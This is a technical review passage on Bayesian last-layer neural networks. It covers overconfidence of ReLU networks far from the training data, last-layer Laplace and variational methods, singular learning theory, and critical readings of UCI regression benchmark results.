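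### Confidence far from the training data

The guarantee concerns ReLU networks. A ReLU unit replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so a network of ReLUs and linear layers is piecewise linear. It divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and inside each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) uses this to prove that such a classifier becomes certain of its answer far from the data. If an input is multiplied by an ever larger number δ, it crosses a few regions and then stays in one. From there on, each score changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the fastest-rising score and the others grows without limit, and the softmax probability of that class tends to 1. This holds for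 almost every direction, as long as no two classes have identical weights in the outer region. Temperature scaling cannot prevent it, because the gap still grows without limit after division by a fixed T.

In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig proved that a Gaussian distribution over the last layer stops this growth in problems with two classes. Let the last-layer weights have mean μ and covariance Σ. By the approximation already used in the two-class Laplace example, the average prediction is the sigmoid of

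z(x) = μᵀφ(x) / √(1 + (π/8) φ(x)ᵀΣφ(x))

Suppose an input has a class score with mean 4 and variance 9. The mean weights alone give a confidence of sigmoid(4) = 0.98. The formula divides the mean score by √(1 + 9π/8) = 2.13, which lowers the confidence to 0.87. In a network without bias terms, scaling the input by δ changes the mean to 4δ and the variance to 9δ². For large δ, the numerator and denominator of z both grow in proportion to δ, so z levels off at 4/√(9π/8) and the confidence tends to 0.89 instead of 1. In the table, the temperature is 2.13, which matches the averaged prediction at a scale of 1.

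| Scale δ | Mean score | Variance | Mean weights only | Temperature scaling | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.25 | 88.1% | 71.9% | 81.1% |
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 98.2% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| 2 | 8 | 36 | 99.97% | 97.7% | 88.7% |
| 10 | 40 | 900 | 100% | 100% | 89.3% |
| Limit | – | – | 100% | 100% | 89.4% |

Averaging lowers the limit that confidence approaches, but confidence still rises with distance. The proof shows that, in any network without biases, confidence rises towards this limit once the input is in the outer region. The theorem therefore does not imply that a Bayesian last layer becomes less confident as inputs become more unusual.

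In the limit of a very large scale, each draw of the weights gives almost all the probability to one class, so the average is the share of draws that favour the predicted class. In the example, that share is the probability that a Gaussian with mean 4 and standard deviation 3 is positive, which is 0.91. The formula gives 0.89 because it is an approximation.

For an arbitrary direction, the theorem bounds the limit by

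sigmoid(‖μ‖ / √(π λ/8))

where ‖μ‖ is the length of the mean weight vector and λ is the smallest variance that Σ has in any direction. The proof assumes two classes, a fixed ReLU backbone and a Gaussian with some variance in every direction. The Gaussian need not be a posterior, so a covariance that someone picked by hand would satisfy the theorem just as well.

The bound can also be too weak to matter. With ‖μ‖ = 4 and λ = 0.01 it is sigmoid(64), which rounds to 1 in standard floating-point arithmetic. The actual limit in a given direction also approaches 1 as data accumulate. If a hundred times more data cut the variance in the example from 9 to 0.09, the limiting confidence would be within a billionth of 1.

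A follow-up paper, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020), traces the remaining overconfidence to how fast the variance grows. The mean score and its standard deviation both grow linearly with distance, so their ratio settles at a constant. If the variance grew with the cube of the distance, the ratio would shrink to zero. In the example, a variance of 9δ³ would give a confidence of 66% at δ = 10 and 55% at δ = 100. A last layer with a finite number of features cannot produce cubic growth on its own, so the paper adds a Gaussian process that corresponds to infinitely many extra ReLU features. Its variance is negligible near the data, so predictions there barely change.

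A network doesn't need random weights to avoid extreme confidence far from its training data. Hein and colleagues proved that classifiers with radial basis functions, whose features fade with distance from the training points, give nearly uniform probabilities far away. According to *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023), adding one extra class to an ordinary network is also enough, and in ReLU networks the extra class dominates the real ones far from the data.

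Some current backbones may avoid this problem because they use layer normalisation, which rescales the values in a layer to a standard mean and spread for each input. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) analyses infinitely wide networks trained to convergence on squared error. Without layer normalisation, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit, but one such layer anywhere in the network keeps the expected output bounded for every input. In the paper's experiments, small ReLU networks without layer normalisation continued the local trend in a straight line beyond the training data, while those with it soon levelled off. The guarantee depends on how training proceeds, because the paper also shows that a normalised network can fit its training data perfectly and still have arbitrarily large outputs elsewhere. DINOv3 backbones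 are vision transformers, which use layer normalisation throughout, so unbounded scores may be rare in them. Bounded scores can still be far too confident. For example, a two-class score that levels off at 10 gives a confidence of 99.995%.

### What the bound leaves open near the data

Ordinary test inputs are not far from the training data. Images cannot be far from it in the theorem's sense because, as Hein and colleagues note, pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so an image cannot be scaled without limit. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that 0.87 is closer than 0.98 to the true frequency of correct answers for a typical test image. In the two-class formula, averaging only moves a prediction towards one half, which helps an overconfident network and harms one that is calibrated or underconfident.

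Under the last-layer Laplace approximation, a wider prior lowers confidence on every input or leaves it unchanged, while a prior variance close to zero returns the original network. A prior wide enough to lower confidence on inputs far from the training data therefore also lowers it on familiar ones. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig chose the width by rewarding high likelihood on validation data and low confidence on random noise. They then tested the network on pairs of classes that are hard to tell apart, and on noise images scaled up by a factor of 100. The table gives the mean confidence, first on ordinary test images and then on the noise.

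| Two classes from | Ordinary network | Temperature scaling | Last-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.9%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 79.4%, 67.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 96.3%, 98.9% | 90.5%, 97.6% | 76.4%, 50.6% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 99.4%, 98.8% | 98.2%, 95.9% | 80.7%, 51.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.5%, 100% | 74.5%, 100% | 66.7%, 53.5% |

The Laplace version behaves as the theorem predicts on noise. But its confidence on real test images is 19 to 28 points lower than the ordinary network's, although the formula never changes which of two classes the network predicts. Networks usually tell even similar MNIST digits apart far more than 79% of the time, so the method almost certainly made the MNIST network underconfident. The Laplace version was also tuned partly on noise, which gave it an advantage over the temperature on the noise test.

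The theorem does not cover more than two classes, and the experiments with more classes are mixed. On noise scaled by 2,000, the last-layer Laplace approximation lowered the ordinary network's mean confidence from 98.7% to 17.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.5% to 5.9% on CIFAR-100. On ten-class MNIST it lowered confidence only from 100% to 99.9%, whereas a Laplace approximation over all layers lowered it to 55.6%.

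Near the data, the effect also depends on how the posterior changes as the training set grows. More data always narrow the posterior when the features are fixed, but can widen it when the backbone is learning too. *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty* (2026) found that in graph neural networks with Bayesian output layers, the weight posterior widened with more training data while the error and the predictive uncertainty both fell. The variance of a score is φᵀΣφ, which can shrink while Σ grows if training moves the features φ into directions where Σ is small. One therefore cannot judge a jointly trained network's uncertainty from the width of its last-layer posterior.

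The features also limit what averaging over the last layer can gain. If the backbone maps an unfamiliar input to the same features as a familiar one, the last layer gives the two inputs the same prediction and variance.

### A separate temperature for each input

The difference between averaging and temperature scaling is clearest in the probit filter of Marković and colleagues, where the factor s(x) acts as a temperature that varies with the input. On in-distribution data, averaging can therefore beat a well-chosen fixed temperature only if s(x) is larger where the network makes more mistakes.

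Suppose, as an invented example, that a two-class network gives every test input a score of 2.94, which means 95% confidence. Half the inputs are familiar, with almost no weight uncertainty, and the network is right on 95% of them. For the other half, weight uncertainty gives the score a variance of 9, and the network is right on 80%. The logistic formula from the ReLU theorem divides the uncertain scores by 2.13, so the averaged predictions match the accuracy on each half, at 95% for the familiar inputs and 80% for the rest. The best single temperature, 1.51, gives 87.5% for every input.

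| | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| One temperature | 0 | 0.377 |
| A temperature for each input | 0 | 0.349 |
| A temperature for each input, if the network is equally accurate on both halves (87.5%) | 0.075 | 0.408 |

The gain appears in the NLL but not in the ECE, which is zero either way because predictions that all have 87.5% confidence are right 87.5% of the time. A study that reports only the ECE could therefore miss the improvement that theory predicts. The last row shows that if the variance is unrelated to the error rate, averaging gives a worse NLL and ECE than a single temperature.

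The derivation does not ensure that the variance tracks the errors. In exact regression and in the probit filter, Σ does not depend on the labels, so the variance measures only how unusual an input is. A familiar input can still be hard to classify, such as a blurred photograph on the border between two common classes. Because s(x) is never below 1, averaging can soften the predictions of the mean weights but not sharpen them, whereas a fitted temperature below 1 can.

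The settings that Marković and colleagues report allow a rough estimate of s(x) in practice. For Food-101, a set of food photographs, they selected a process noise q of 1.93 × 10⁻⁶ and batches of 1,024 images. In the filter's steady state, a feature direction with mean square c adds about √(qc/1,024) to the average variance of a class score. Their largest backbone has 1,280 features with a mean square between 0.01 and 0.06. The total variance over all directions is at most about 0.014, so s(x) is at most about 1.007 for a typical image. For Oxford Pets, where the selected q was 0.00139, the same calculation gives about 1.1 to 1.2. These figures assume that test images resemble training images.

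On Food-101, averaging hardly changes the prediction for an ordinary image, so any advantage in NLL must come almost entirely from the mean weights. But in a direction where no training image has a feature component, the weight variance stays near its starting value of 1. For a new input, a component of squared length 5 in that direction would raise s(x) to about 2.5. This argument therefore predicts larger benefits on unfamiliar inputs than on a standard test set.

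### When averaging can change the predicted class

Because averaging has no effect on accuracy in the probit filter, an accuracy gain there must come from different mean weights, or from different features if the backbone is also training. Marković and colleagues prove that within each batch their algorithm converges to the MAP estimate of one yes-or-no regression per class, given the prior carried over from earlier batches. On frozen features, a deterministic classifier with the same mean weights would have the same accuracy. An accuracy gain on frozen features would therefore be evidence for a better way of fitting a linear layer, and uncertainty about the weights would affect accuracy only through the fitting.

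Averaging leaves the predicted class unchanged in the filter because all classes share one covariance. Under VBLL and the full Laplace approximation, the variance can differ between classes, so the predicted class can change. Suppose that class A has a score of exactly 1, while the scores of B and C average 0.9 and 0.8 and are each independently equally likely to be 3 above or 3 below their average. The average scores give A 37%, B 33% and C 30%. Averaging the probabilities over the four combinations gives A 26%, B 38% and C 36%, so the predicted class changes from A to B. A has the highest score only when B and C are both low, which happens a quarter of the time.

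With only two classes and Gaussian scores, the exact average never changes the predicted class, because the difference between the scores is symmetric about its mean. Approximations can change it. Kristiadi and colleagues use a common one that divides each class's score by its own factor, √(1 + πv/8) for a score with variance v, before applying the softmax. Take scores of 2 and 1.5 with variances of 9 and 0.5. The rescaled scores are 0.94 and 1.37, so the approximation predicts the second class, although the exact average gives the first a higher probability. A small change in accuracy after averaging may therefore come from the approximation, and one can check this by drawing samples of the weights.

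### Point estimates and averages in singular models

An argument from singular learning theory does predict that averaging improves on a point estimate even for familiar inputs. This theory studies models in which many settings of the weights give the same predictions. A model is regular if different weights always give different predictions and the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the predictions respond to small changes in the weights, is positive definite, and singular otherwise. Neural networks are singular. For example, doubling the weights and bias that feed a ReLU unit and halving the weights that lead out of it leaves the output unchanged.

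Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, apply results by the statistician Sumio Watanabe. The quantity of interest is the expected KL divergence between the true distribution of outcomes and the predicted one after n training examples. This equals the amount by which the test NLL exceeds the lowest achievable value. To leading order it is

λ/n for the Bayes posterior predictive

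C/n for the MAP or maximum likelihood estimate

As t approaches zero, the prior volume of weights whose KL divergence from the truth is below t shrinks like t^λ, where λ is the real log canonical threshold. In a regular model with d weights, λ and C both equal d/2, so averaging gains nothing at this order. In a singular model, λ is at most d/2 and C is generally larger than λ. With λ = 50 and C = 200, for example, the excess NLL after 10,000 examples would be 0.005 for the average and 0.02 for the point estimate.

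These formulas assume that n is large, the posterior is exact and the network can represent the truth exactly. Murfet and colleagues caution that an approximate posterior, such as one from variational inference, may have a different coefficient.

They tested whether treating only the final layers as Bayesian captures some of the advantage. Their networks had three inputs and three outputs. A backbone with one or five hidden layers of five ReLU units led into two final layers of nine weights each, with or without a ReLU between them. The data came from a network of the same form with random weights, plus noise of variance 1. They trained each network by gradient descent on the squared error for 5,000 passes. They then froze the early layers, sampled the final weights with a self-tuning form of HMC and kept 1,000 samples. They repeated this on 30 datasets for each setting and measured the error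 on 10,000 test points. The table gives the slope of the error against 1/n, which estimates λ or C.

| Backbone, final layers | Point estimate | HMC, last layer | HMC, last two layers | Laplace, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer, no final ReLU | 10.7 | 6.4 | 9.7 | 2,155 |
| 5 hidden layers, no final ReLU | 1.44 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 2,039 |
| 1 hidden layer, final ReLU | 5.3 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 1,121 |
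| 5 hidden layers, final ReLU | 1.98 | 1.47 | 0.84 | 1,416 |

Sampling the last layer cut the slope by 10% to 41%. The gaps were wider when the point estimate was trained on small batches. For example, with one hidden layer and a final ReLU, the slope was 35.6 for the point estimate and 10.7 for the sampled last layer. Sampling also beat the point estimate when the network could not represent the process that generated the data exactly, but with five hidden layers the straight-line fits for such data explained less than 30% of the variation. The published results for such data are identical to the last digit for full-batch and small-batch training, so at least one set is probably a mistake.

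### The linear last layer is a regular model

The theory does not explain the gains from sampling the last layer alone. Once the earlier layers are frozen, the last layer is a linear regression on fixed features. If the features vary in every direction, different weights give different predictions and the Fisher information is positive definite, so λ and C are both d/2. Redundant features do not restore the advantage of averaging. If two features are always equal, raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the predictions unchanged. These equivalent settings form a straight line, and λ and C are both half the number of remaining directions. λ and C are also equal for the softmax, where adding the same vector to every class's weights leaves the predictions unchanged. Larger gaps between λ and C arise where the set of equivalent weights has irregular points such as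 crossings, which come from multiplying layers together.

Murfet and colleagues expected the Laplace approximation to be sound for the last layer alone, as it is in regular models, but it did hundreds of times worse than the point estimate. They do not explain why. The approximation is exact for a linear layer with known noise variance, so a correct version should come close to HMC. They must have computed it incorrectly, perhaps by getting the scale of the Hessian wrong, so their results are not evidence against last-layer Laplace methods.

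HMC's advantage more likely came from the prior. The sampled layer had a standard Gaussian prior, while the description of the point estimate's training mentions only the squared error. The true weights came from PyTorch's default initialisation, which for a layer with three inputs draws values between −0.58 and 0.58, so a prior that favours small weights probably helped. Ordinary weight decay would have had a similar effect. The experiment did not include a prediction from the mean of the sampled weights, which would have separated the effect of the prior from that of averaging. The results also did not follow the degree of singularity: sampling the last two layers, which do form a singular model, was clearly better than sampling only the last in one setting, clearly worse in another and about equal in two. Murfet and colleagues suggest that the sampler struggled with the singular case.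 On the separate question of whether to make earlier layers random too, *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) reports no regime in which stopping at the last layer worsens the fit of randomly initialised networks.

In the regular case, for regression with correct features, a known noise variance σ² and a very wide prior, the gain from averaging depends on h = φᵀVφ/σ², the ratio of weight variance to noise variance at a test input. Averaged over possible training sets, the excess NLL is h/2 for the plug-in prediction and ½ ln(1 + h) for the posterior predictive.

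| h | Plug-in | Posterior predictive | Gain from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.00002 |
| 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.048 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 3.8 |

For test inputs that resemble the training data, h is on average about the number of features divided by the number of examples, provided there are many more examples than features. When h is small, the gain from averaging is about h²/4, so halving the number of examples roughly quadruples it. With 1,280 features and 128,000 examples, h is about 0.01 and averaging gains almost nothing.

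Even this overstates the advantage over a good baseline. If h were the same for every input, the posterior predictive would be a Gaussian with variance σ²(1 + h), and a deterministic network with its noise variance refit on validation data would give the same distribution. As with a single temperature in classification, the Bayesian last layer can improve on this baseline only because h varies between inputs. It varies a lot when the training set is small relative to the number of features, or when some test inputs have features in directions that the training data barely cover.

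## Regression experiments

Averaging over the last layer leaves a regression network's point prediction unchanged, so it can affect the NLL but not the RMSE. Any change in RMSE comes from different weights or features. Most tests use the UCI datasets, which are small tables from a public repository at the University of California, Irvine. Boston contains 506 house prices, and Yacht contains 308 measurements of hull drag. Others cover concrete strength, the heating needs of buildings (Energy), the output of a power plant (Power) and wine ratings.

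### Tuned networks on nine datasets

Ober and Rasmussen trained ReLU networks with one or two hidden layers of 50 units on nine of these datasets. They compared a deterministic network, the same network with a Bayesian last layer fitted to its features afterwards, and several networks trained on the marginal likelihood. For almost every model, including the deterministic one, they chose the learning rate, training length and regularisation with 50 rounds of Bayesian optimisation on validation data. The table gives the test NLL for two hidden layers. The last column is for the version with a prior on the noise variance, whose settings they also tuned.

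| Dataset | Deterministic | Bayesian last layer fitted afterwards | Trained on the marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 2.85 | 2.71 | 2.58 |
| Concrete | 3.20 | 3.20 | 3.08 |
| Energy | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Kin8nm (robot arm) | −1.20 | −1.24 | −1.25 |
| Naval (ship turbine) | −5.70 | −6.65 | −7.96 |
| Power | 2.80 | 2.78 | 2.73 |
| Protein | 2.89 | 2.86 | 2.78 |
| Wine | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
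| Yacht | 2.03 | 1.75 | 0.99 |

Fitting the last layer after training improved the NLL on seven datasets, and training on the marginal likelihood improved it on eight. Some of these gains are small relative to the noise. On Boston, for example, fitting the last layer after training improved the NLL by 0.14, but the standard errors of the two scores are 0.19 and 0.11. The pattern is clearer across all splits, where the average rank among the ten models compared was 6.9 for the original network, 5.5 with the last layer fitted after training, and 3.3 with training on the marginal likelihood.

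Accuracy improved too, with RMSE falling from 3.99 to 3.90 and then 3.70 on Power, and from 4.33 to 4.24 and then 3.88 on Protein. On both datasets, the whole gain in NLL came from these smaller errors, and the input-dependent variance of the Bayesian last layer added nothing measurable. If a Gaussian prediction has the same variance for every input, its NLL is lowest when that variance equals the mean squared error, and is then 1.42 + ln(RMSE). For the three RMSEs on Protein, this formula gives 2.88, 2.86 and 2.78, almost exactly what the networks scored. The match is just as close on Power.

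On Boston, the constant-variance formula gives an NLL of 2.60 for the deterministic network, but its actual NLL is 2.85. The network learned its noise variance on the training data, where its errors were smaller, so it was overconfident on the test data. The Bayesian last layer fitted afterwards had an actual NLL of 2.71, closer to the 2.57 the formula gives for it, so part of its gain comes from correcting the noise variance.

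The Bayesian last layer also helped on the Naval dataset, but for a different reason. The deterministic network had an NLL of −5.70 on both the training and the test data, so it was not overfitting, and uncertainty about its weights can hardly have been the problem. The Bayesian last layer reached −6.65, probably because exact regression on the features fit the weights and the noise variance more precisely than gradient descent had.

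The theory for fixed features predicts that averaging will matter little here. With 51 last-layer weights, including the bias, and about 455 training examples on Boston, the ratio of weight variance to noise variance is about 0.11 for a typical input. The expected gain from averaging is then about 0.003, far too small for these experiments to detect.

The good results also depended on the tuning. Ober and Rasmussen repeated everything with settings a practitioner might choose by intuition, such as a learning rate of 0.001 and a prior variance of 1. The NLL of the best model rose from 2.58 to 7.76 on Boston and from 0.98 to 12.49 on Wine, but barely changed on Energy. The deterministic network also got worse, with an NLL of 17.22 on Boston and 2.36 on Wine. Variational inference over all the weights, with no tuning, scored 2.82 on Boston and 0.98 on Wine. Ober and Rasmussen suggest that the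 neural linear models need careful regularisation of the backbone, which a distribution over every weight partly supplies. Training a Bayesian last layer once takes little compute, but 50 rounds of tuning take more than training the five networks of a typical deep ensemble.

### Splits with a gap

Ordinary splits draw the training and test data from the same distribution, where weight uncertainty matters least. Ober and Rasmussen therefore also used "gap" splits, which Foong and colleagues introduced in 2019. For each input column, they sorted the rows by that column, held out the middle third for testing and trained on the two ends. A good model's predictions should be less certain in the gap. The table gives the NLL on four of the nine datasets, again for two hidden layers.

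| Dataset | Deterministic | Bayesian last layer fitted afterwards | Marginal likelihood, weight decay | Marginal likelihood, noise prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 3.60 | 3.54 | 5.14 | 4.22 |
| Energy | 6.55 | 5.89 | 95.8 | 3.87 |
| Naval | 61.2 | 41.7 | 12,295 | 2.29 |
| Power | 2.89 | 2.87 | 3.37 | 3.13 |

Fitting a Bayesian last layer after training hardly helped. Its NLL was still catastrophic at 41.7, which means that the posterior variance stayed small in the gap while the errors grew. The version with the noise prior avoided the worst failures on Energy and Naval, but it did worse than the deterministic network on Concrete and Power. The version with weight decay did worst of all, although on ordinary splits it had a better average rank than both the deterministic network and the layer fitted after training. The noise-prior version did worse with more hidden layers. With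 only one, its NLL on Naval was 1.17.

*Latent Derivative Bayesian Last Layer Networks* (Watson, Lin et al., 2021) criticises these splits. Each split removes the middle third of the data along a different column, so the standard error across splits mostly reflects how much each column matters to the target. The missing region also may not be unusual. If the function is nearly linear there, a crude and overconfident model will score well, which may be why the deterministic network looks fine on Concrete and Power.

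### How the marginal likelihood overfits

The marginal likelihood penalizes flexibility only in the last-layer weights. On Boston, with 13 inputs and two hidden layers of 50 units, the last layer has 51 weights and the backbone has 3,250. The objective treats the backbone weights as fixed, so it does not penalize the flexibility gained by choosing them.

Suppose, in an extreme case, that the backbone learns one feature that equals the target for every training example and sets all the others to zero. The last layer then fits the training data exactly with a single weight of 1. Cutting the noise variance by a factor of 100 lowers the negative log marginal likelihood by 2.3 for each training example and raises the determinant term by only 2.3 in total. With 100 examples, the decrease is 230 and the increase is 2.3, so training drives the noise variance toward zero.

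When a single learned feature fits 100 standardised targets, the posterior variance of its weight is about a hundredth of the noise variance. At an input in a gap in the data where the feature equals 1, the predictive variance is therefore only about 1% larger than the noise variance, even though the feature's value there was not fitted to any data. Watson and colleagues describe the same collapse in real networks, where the learned features converge on the mean function and leave the posterior few alternatives to cover.

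Early stopping on validation data reduces overfitting on ordinary splits but does not eliminate it. In Watson and colleagues' experiments on the Boston housing data, a leaky-ReLU network with a Bayesian last layer, trained on the marginal likelihood, had an RMSE of 0.23 on the training data and 4.19 on the test data. A deterministic network trained with weight decay had RMSEs of 0.64 and 3.02. The Bayesian network's predicted standard deviation was about 4.2, which matches its test error. Its uncertainty estimates were therefore wide enough, but its predictions were less accurate than the deterministic network's.

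### A prior on the slope

Watson and colleagues proposed a remedy that acts on the slope of the prediction, meaning its derivative with respect to the inputs. The slope is Jᵀw, where J holds the derivatives of the features at some input and w is the weight vector. Because w is Gaussian with covariance V, the slope is Gaussian with covariance JᵀVJ. The training data do not include slopes, so the predicted slopes should remain uncertain. The method adds to the training objective the KL divergence from a fixed zero-mean Gaussian over slopes to the distribution that the model implies. It computes this penalty at the training inputs with a little noise added.

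A network can satisfy the penalty only if its features still allow different slopes through the same data. Uncertainty about the slope then makes the prediction more uncertain farther from a data point. To first order, a slope variance of 1 adds 0.25 to the prediction's variance at a distance of 0.5.

Watson and colleagues built four regression tasks with gaps in the training data: carbon dioxide measurements from Mauna Loa, a cart that swings up a pole, and two robot arms. For the Sarcos arm, networks with two hidden layers of 200 units trained on 19,172 examples and had to predict a motor's torque in a pose missing from the training data. The paper reports the entropy of the predictions, which for a Gaussian can be converted into a typical standard deviation. The table shows these standard deviations for the leaky-ReLU networks.

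| Sarcos arm | Stated standard deviation, training data | Stated standard deviation, gap | RMSE, gap | NLL, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 0.17 | 0.17 | 3.27 | 199 |
| Bayesian last layer | 0.12 | 0.14 | 3.69 | 380 |
| Bayesian last layer with slope prior | 0.18 | 0.27 | 2.80 | 52 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.07 | 1.0 | 3.01 | 7.6 |
| Gaussian process | 0.15 | 0.93 | 2.75 | 5.1 |

The width of the ordinary Bayesian last layer's predictions grew from 0.12 to 0.14, while its errors rose to 3.69. It scored worse than the deterministic network because it started from a smaller noise variance. The slope prior helped, but the predictions were still ten times too narrow. Those of the ensemble and the Gaussian process were too narrow by a factor of about three.

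The prior improved the NLL over the ordinary Bayesian last layer on all four tasks, with both leaky-ReLU and tanh units. On the carbon dioxide data it gave the lowest NLL of any method (2.04, against 2.42 for dropout, which averages over networks with randomly deleted units). On both robot arms, its NLL with tanh units was worse than the deterministic network's (170 against 121 and 107 against 27). The gains were smaller on ordinary UCI splits, and on Energy the prior raised the NLL from 0.69 to 0.81. Watson and colleagues concluded that the prior did not make the Bayesian last layer competitive with Gaussian processes, dropout or ensembles on these regression tasks. They also said they did not know how best to set the prior for a given task.

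### Tuning the uncertainty outside the data

Fiedler and Lucia kept the marginal likelihood for training and changed one number afterwards: α, which in their notation is the ratio of the prior variance of the weights to the noise variance. They proved an identity that shows what this ratio does. Take the features of a new input and write them as a combination of the training features, with coefficients ν that sum to one, plus a leftover vector e. The weight variance of the prediction, divided by the noise variance, equals the smallest possible value of

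‖ν‖² + α‖e‖²

α hardly matters when the new features lie in the flat space that the training features span, because e can then be zero. When they lie outside it, e cannot be zero, and the leftover term grows in proportion to α. For features at a squared distance of 0.5 from that space, the term is 0.5 when α is 1 and 50 when α is 100.

The training features have no leftover component, so the training data contain almost no information about α. In Fiedler and Lucia's one-dimensional example, the marginal likelihood barely changes as α increases past its optimum, and the optimal α gives overconfident predictions. They therefore choose α by maximising the log-likelihood of validation data, holding everything else fixed.

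One experiment used a simulated problem with one input and two outputs, and networks with tanh layers of 20 units. The results are average test log-likelihoods, so higher is better.

| Model | α from the marginal likelihood | α from validation data |
|---|---|---|
| Features trained on the marginal likelihood | −18.14 | −1.83 |
| Features trained on squared error | −19.20 | −1.95 |

On this problem, tuning the scalar α mattered far more than how the features were learned. Tuning α raised the test log-likelihood by about 16 or 17, while training the features on the marginal likelihood raised it by about 1 before tuning and 0.12 after. The training log-likelihood barely changed. Variational inference over all the weights gave a test log-likelihood of −2.30.

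There are two reasons for caution in tuning α on validation data. First, the data must include inputs outside the training range, because points similar to the training data are no more useful for choosing α than the training data. Someone who has such data could also add some of it to the training set. Second, raising α widens the prediction intervals only if the backbone gives unfamiliar inputs features outside the span of the training features. Fiedler and Lucia argue that the determinant term encourages this, because it favours features that occupy few directions and leaves the others available to distinguish new inputs. In the collapse described by Watson and colleagues, the backbone also uses few directions, but it maps new inputs into the same ones, so no value of α would help. An experiment on one simulated function can't show how often each outcome occurs.

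### VBLL against a deterministic network

In 2024, Harrison and colleagues tested VBLL on six UCI datasets, using two hidden layers of 50 leaky-ReLU units and 20 random splits. They took the competing methods' scores from Watson and colleagues without rerunning the methods. The MAP baseline is a deterministic network, although Harrison and colleagues describe it as a trained network with a Bayesian last layer fitted afterwards. Watson and colleagues, who ran it, describe it as ordinary training with weight decay, and its predicted uncertainty is the same on the training data and in the gaps, which would not happen with a Bayesian last layer.

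The middle column below gives the NLL that the deterministic baseline would have with the best constant noise variance, calculated from its RMSE as 1.42 + ln(RMSE). This is slightly optimistic because it sets the variance using the test errors, whereas in practice one would have to estimate it from validation data.

| Dataset | VBLL NLL | MAP NLL | MAP NLL, best constant variance | VBLL RMSE | MAP RMSE |
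|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 2.55 ± 0.06 | 2.60 ± 0.07 | 2.52 | 2.92 ± 0.12 | 3.02 ± 0.17 |
| Concrete | 3.22 ± 0.07 | 3.04 ± 0.04 | 2.98 | 5.09 ± 0.13 | 4.75 ± 0.12 |
| Energy | 1.37 ± 0.08 | 1.44 ± 0.09 | 0.78 | 0.87 ± 0.04 | 0.53 ± 0.01 |
| Power | 2.73 ± 0.01 | 2.77 ± 0.01 | 2.76 | 3.68 ± 0.03 | 3.81 ± 0.04 |
| Wine | 1.02 ± 0.03 | 0.96 ± 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.65 ± 0.01 | 0.63 ± 0.01 |
| Yacht | 1.29 ± 0.17 | 5.14 ± 1.62 | 1.36 | 0.86 ± 0.17 | 0.94 ± 0.09 |

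VBLL had better NLL than the baseline on four datasets and better RMSE on three. If the error bars are standard errors, the NLL difference exceeds twice the combined error on only three datasets, with VBLL better on Power and Yacht and worse on Concrete. VBLL is also worse on Wine, but by slightly less than twice the combined error. For RMSE, VBLL is clearly better only on Power, and its error on Energy is 64% larger than the baseline's.

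A constant noise variance would remove most of VBLL's advantage. The deterministic network would then be ahead or about level on every dataset except Power, where VBLL is more accurate and keeps a lead of 0.03. VBLL's large win on Yacht mostly reflects a baseline whose noise variance was far too small. It also depends on the activation. With tanh units, the same baseline had an NLL of 1.77, and its RMSE of 0.39 was less than half of VBLL's. The tuned deterministic network of Ober and Rasmussen scored 0.82 on Energy, against 1.37 for VBLL, though the two papers used different training procedures.

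The ensemble of five networks beat VBLL on both NLL and RMSE on all six datasets, with an NLL of 0.58 on Energy and 0.35 on Yacht. Dropout beat VBLL on both scores on Boston, Concrete, Energy and Wine, and lost on Power and Yacht. Harrison and colleagues set these methods apart because they need several passes through the network for each prediction, whereas VBLL needs one. That is a fair reason to prefer VBLL when prediction has to be fast, but not to prefer it over the deterministic baseline, which also needs only one pass. Two entries for Energy in their tables look like misprints. One gives the slope-prior method an NLL of 4.80, where Watson and colleagues report 0.81, and the other gives VBLL with a random backbone an implausible RMSE of 0.062.

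Harrison and colleagues suggest that VBLL overfits less than a Bayesian last layer trained on the exact marginal likelihood because its prior is fixed, because variational methods cope better with wrong model assumptions, and because the approximation uses the data less efficiently. The results only partly support this. VBLL's NLL was lower on Boston (2.55 against 2.90), Power and Yacht, equal on Wine, and higher on Concrete and Energy (1.37 against 0.69). Watson and colleagues had tried a similar variational bound on batches of data and found that it usually did worse on real data than exact training. Tuning may explain part of the difference between the two studies, since Watson and colleagues set the learning rate by hand for every pair of model and dataset, while Harrison and colleagues used a single learning rate and weight decay throughout.

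### What small datasets can show

These experiments, from 2019 to 2024, are good at exposing large failures, such as an NLL in the hundreds in a gap in the training data or a model that performs very badly without tuning. They are poor at ranking methods whose NLLs differ by a few hundredths. For example, a test split of Energy has 77 buildings. The deterministic network's predicted standard deviation there was about 0.28, so a single error of 2.5 would have an NLL of 38 and raise the average by 0.5. Averaging over twenty random splits reduces this effect, but the splits reuse the same 768 rows, so the standard errors do not show how the methods would compare on a new sample of buildings.

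With 50 features, even Boston has nine training examples for every last-layer weight, so it may not show the advantage that Bayesian methods ought to have on small datasets. Testing the effect of averaging over the last-layer weights would require far more features per example, as when someone fits a wide pretrained backbone to a few hundred measurements. Ober and Rasmussen saw overfitting grow from one hidden layer to two and expected it to worsen with further depth, so results for these shallow networks may not carry over to deep ones trained on the marginal likelihood.

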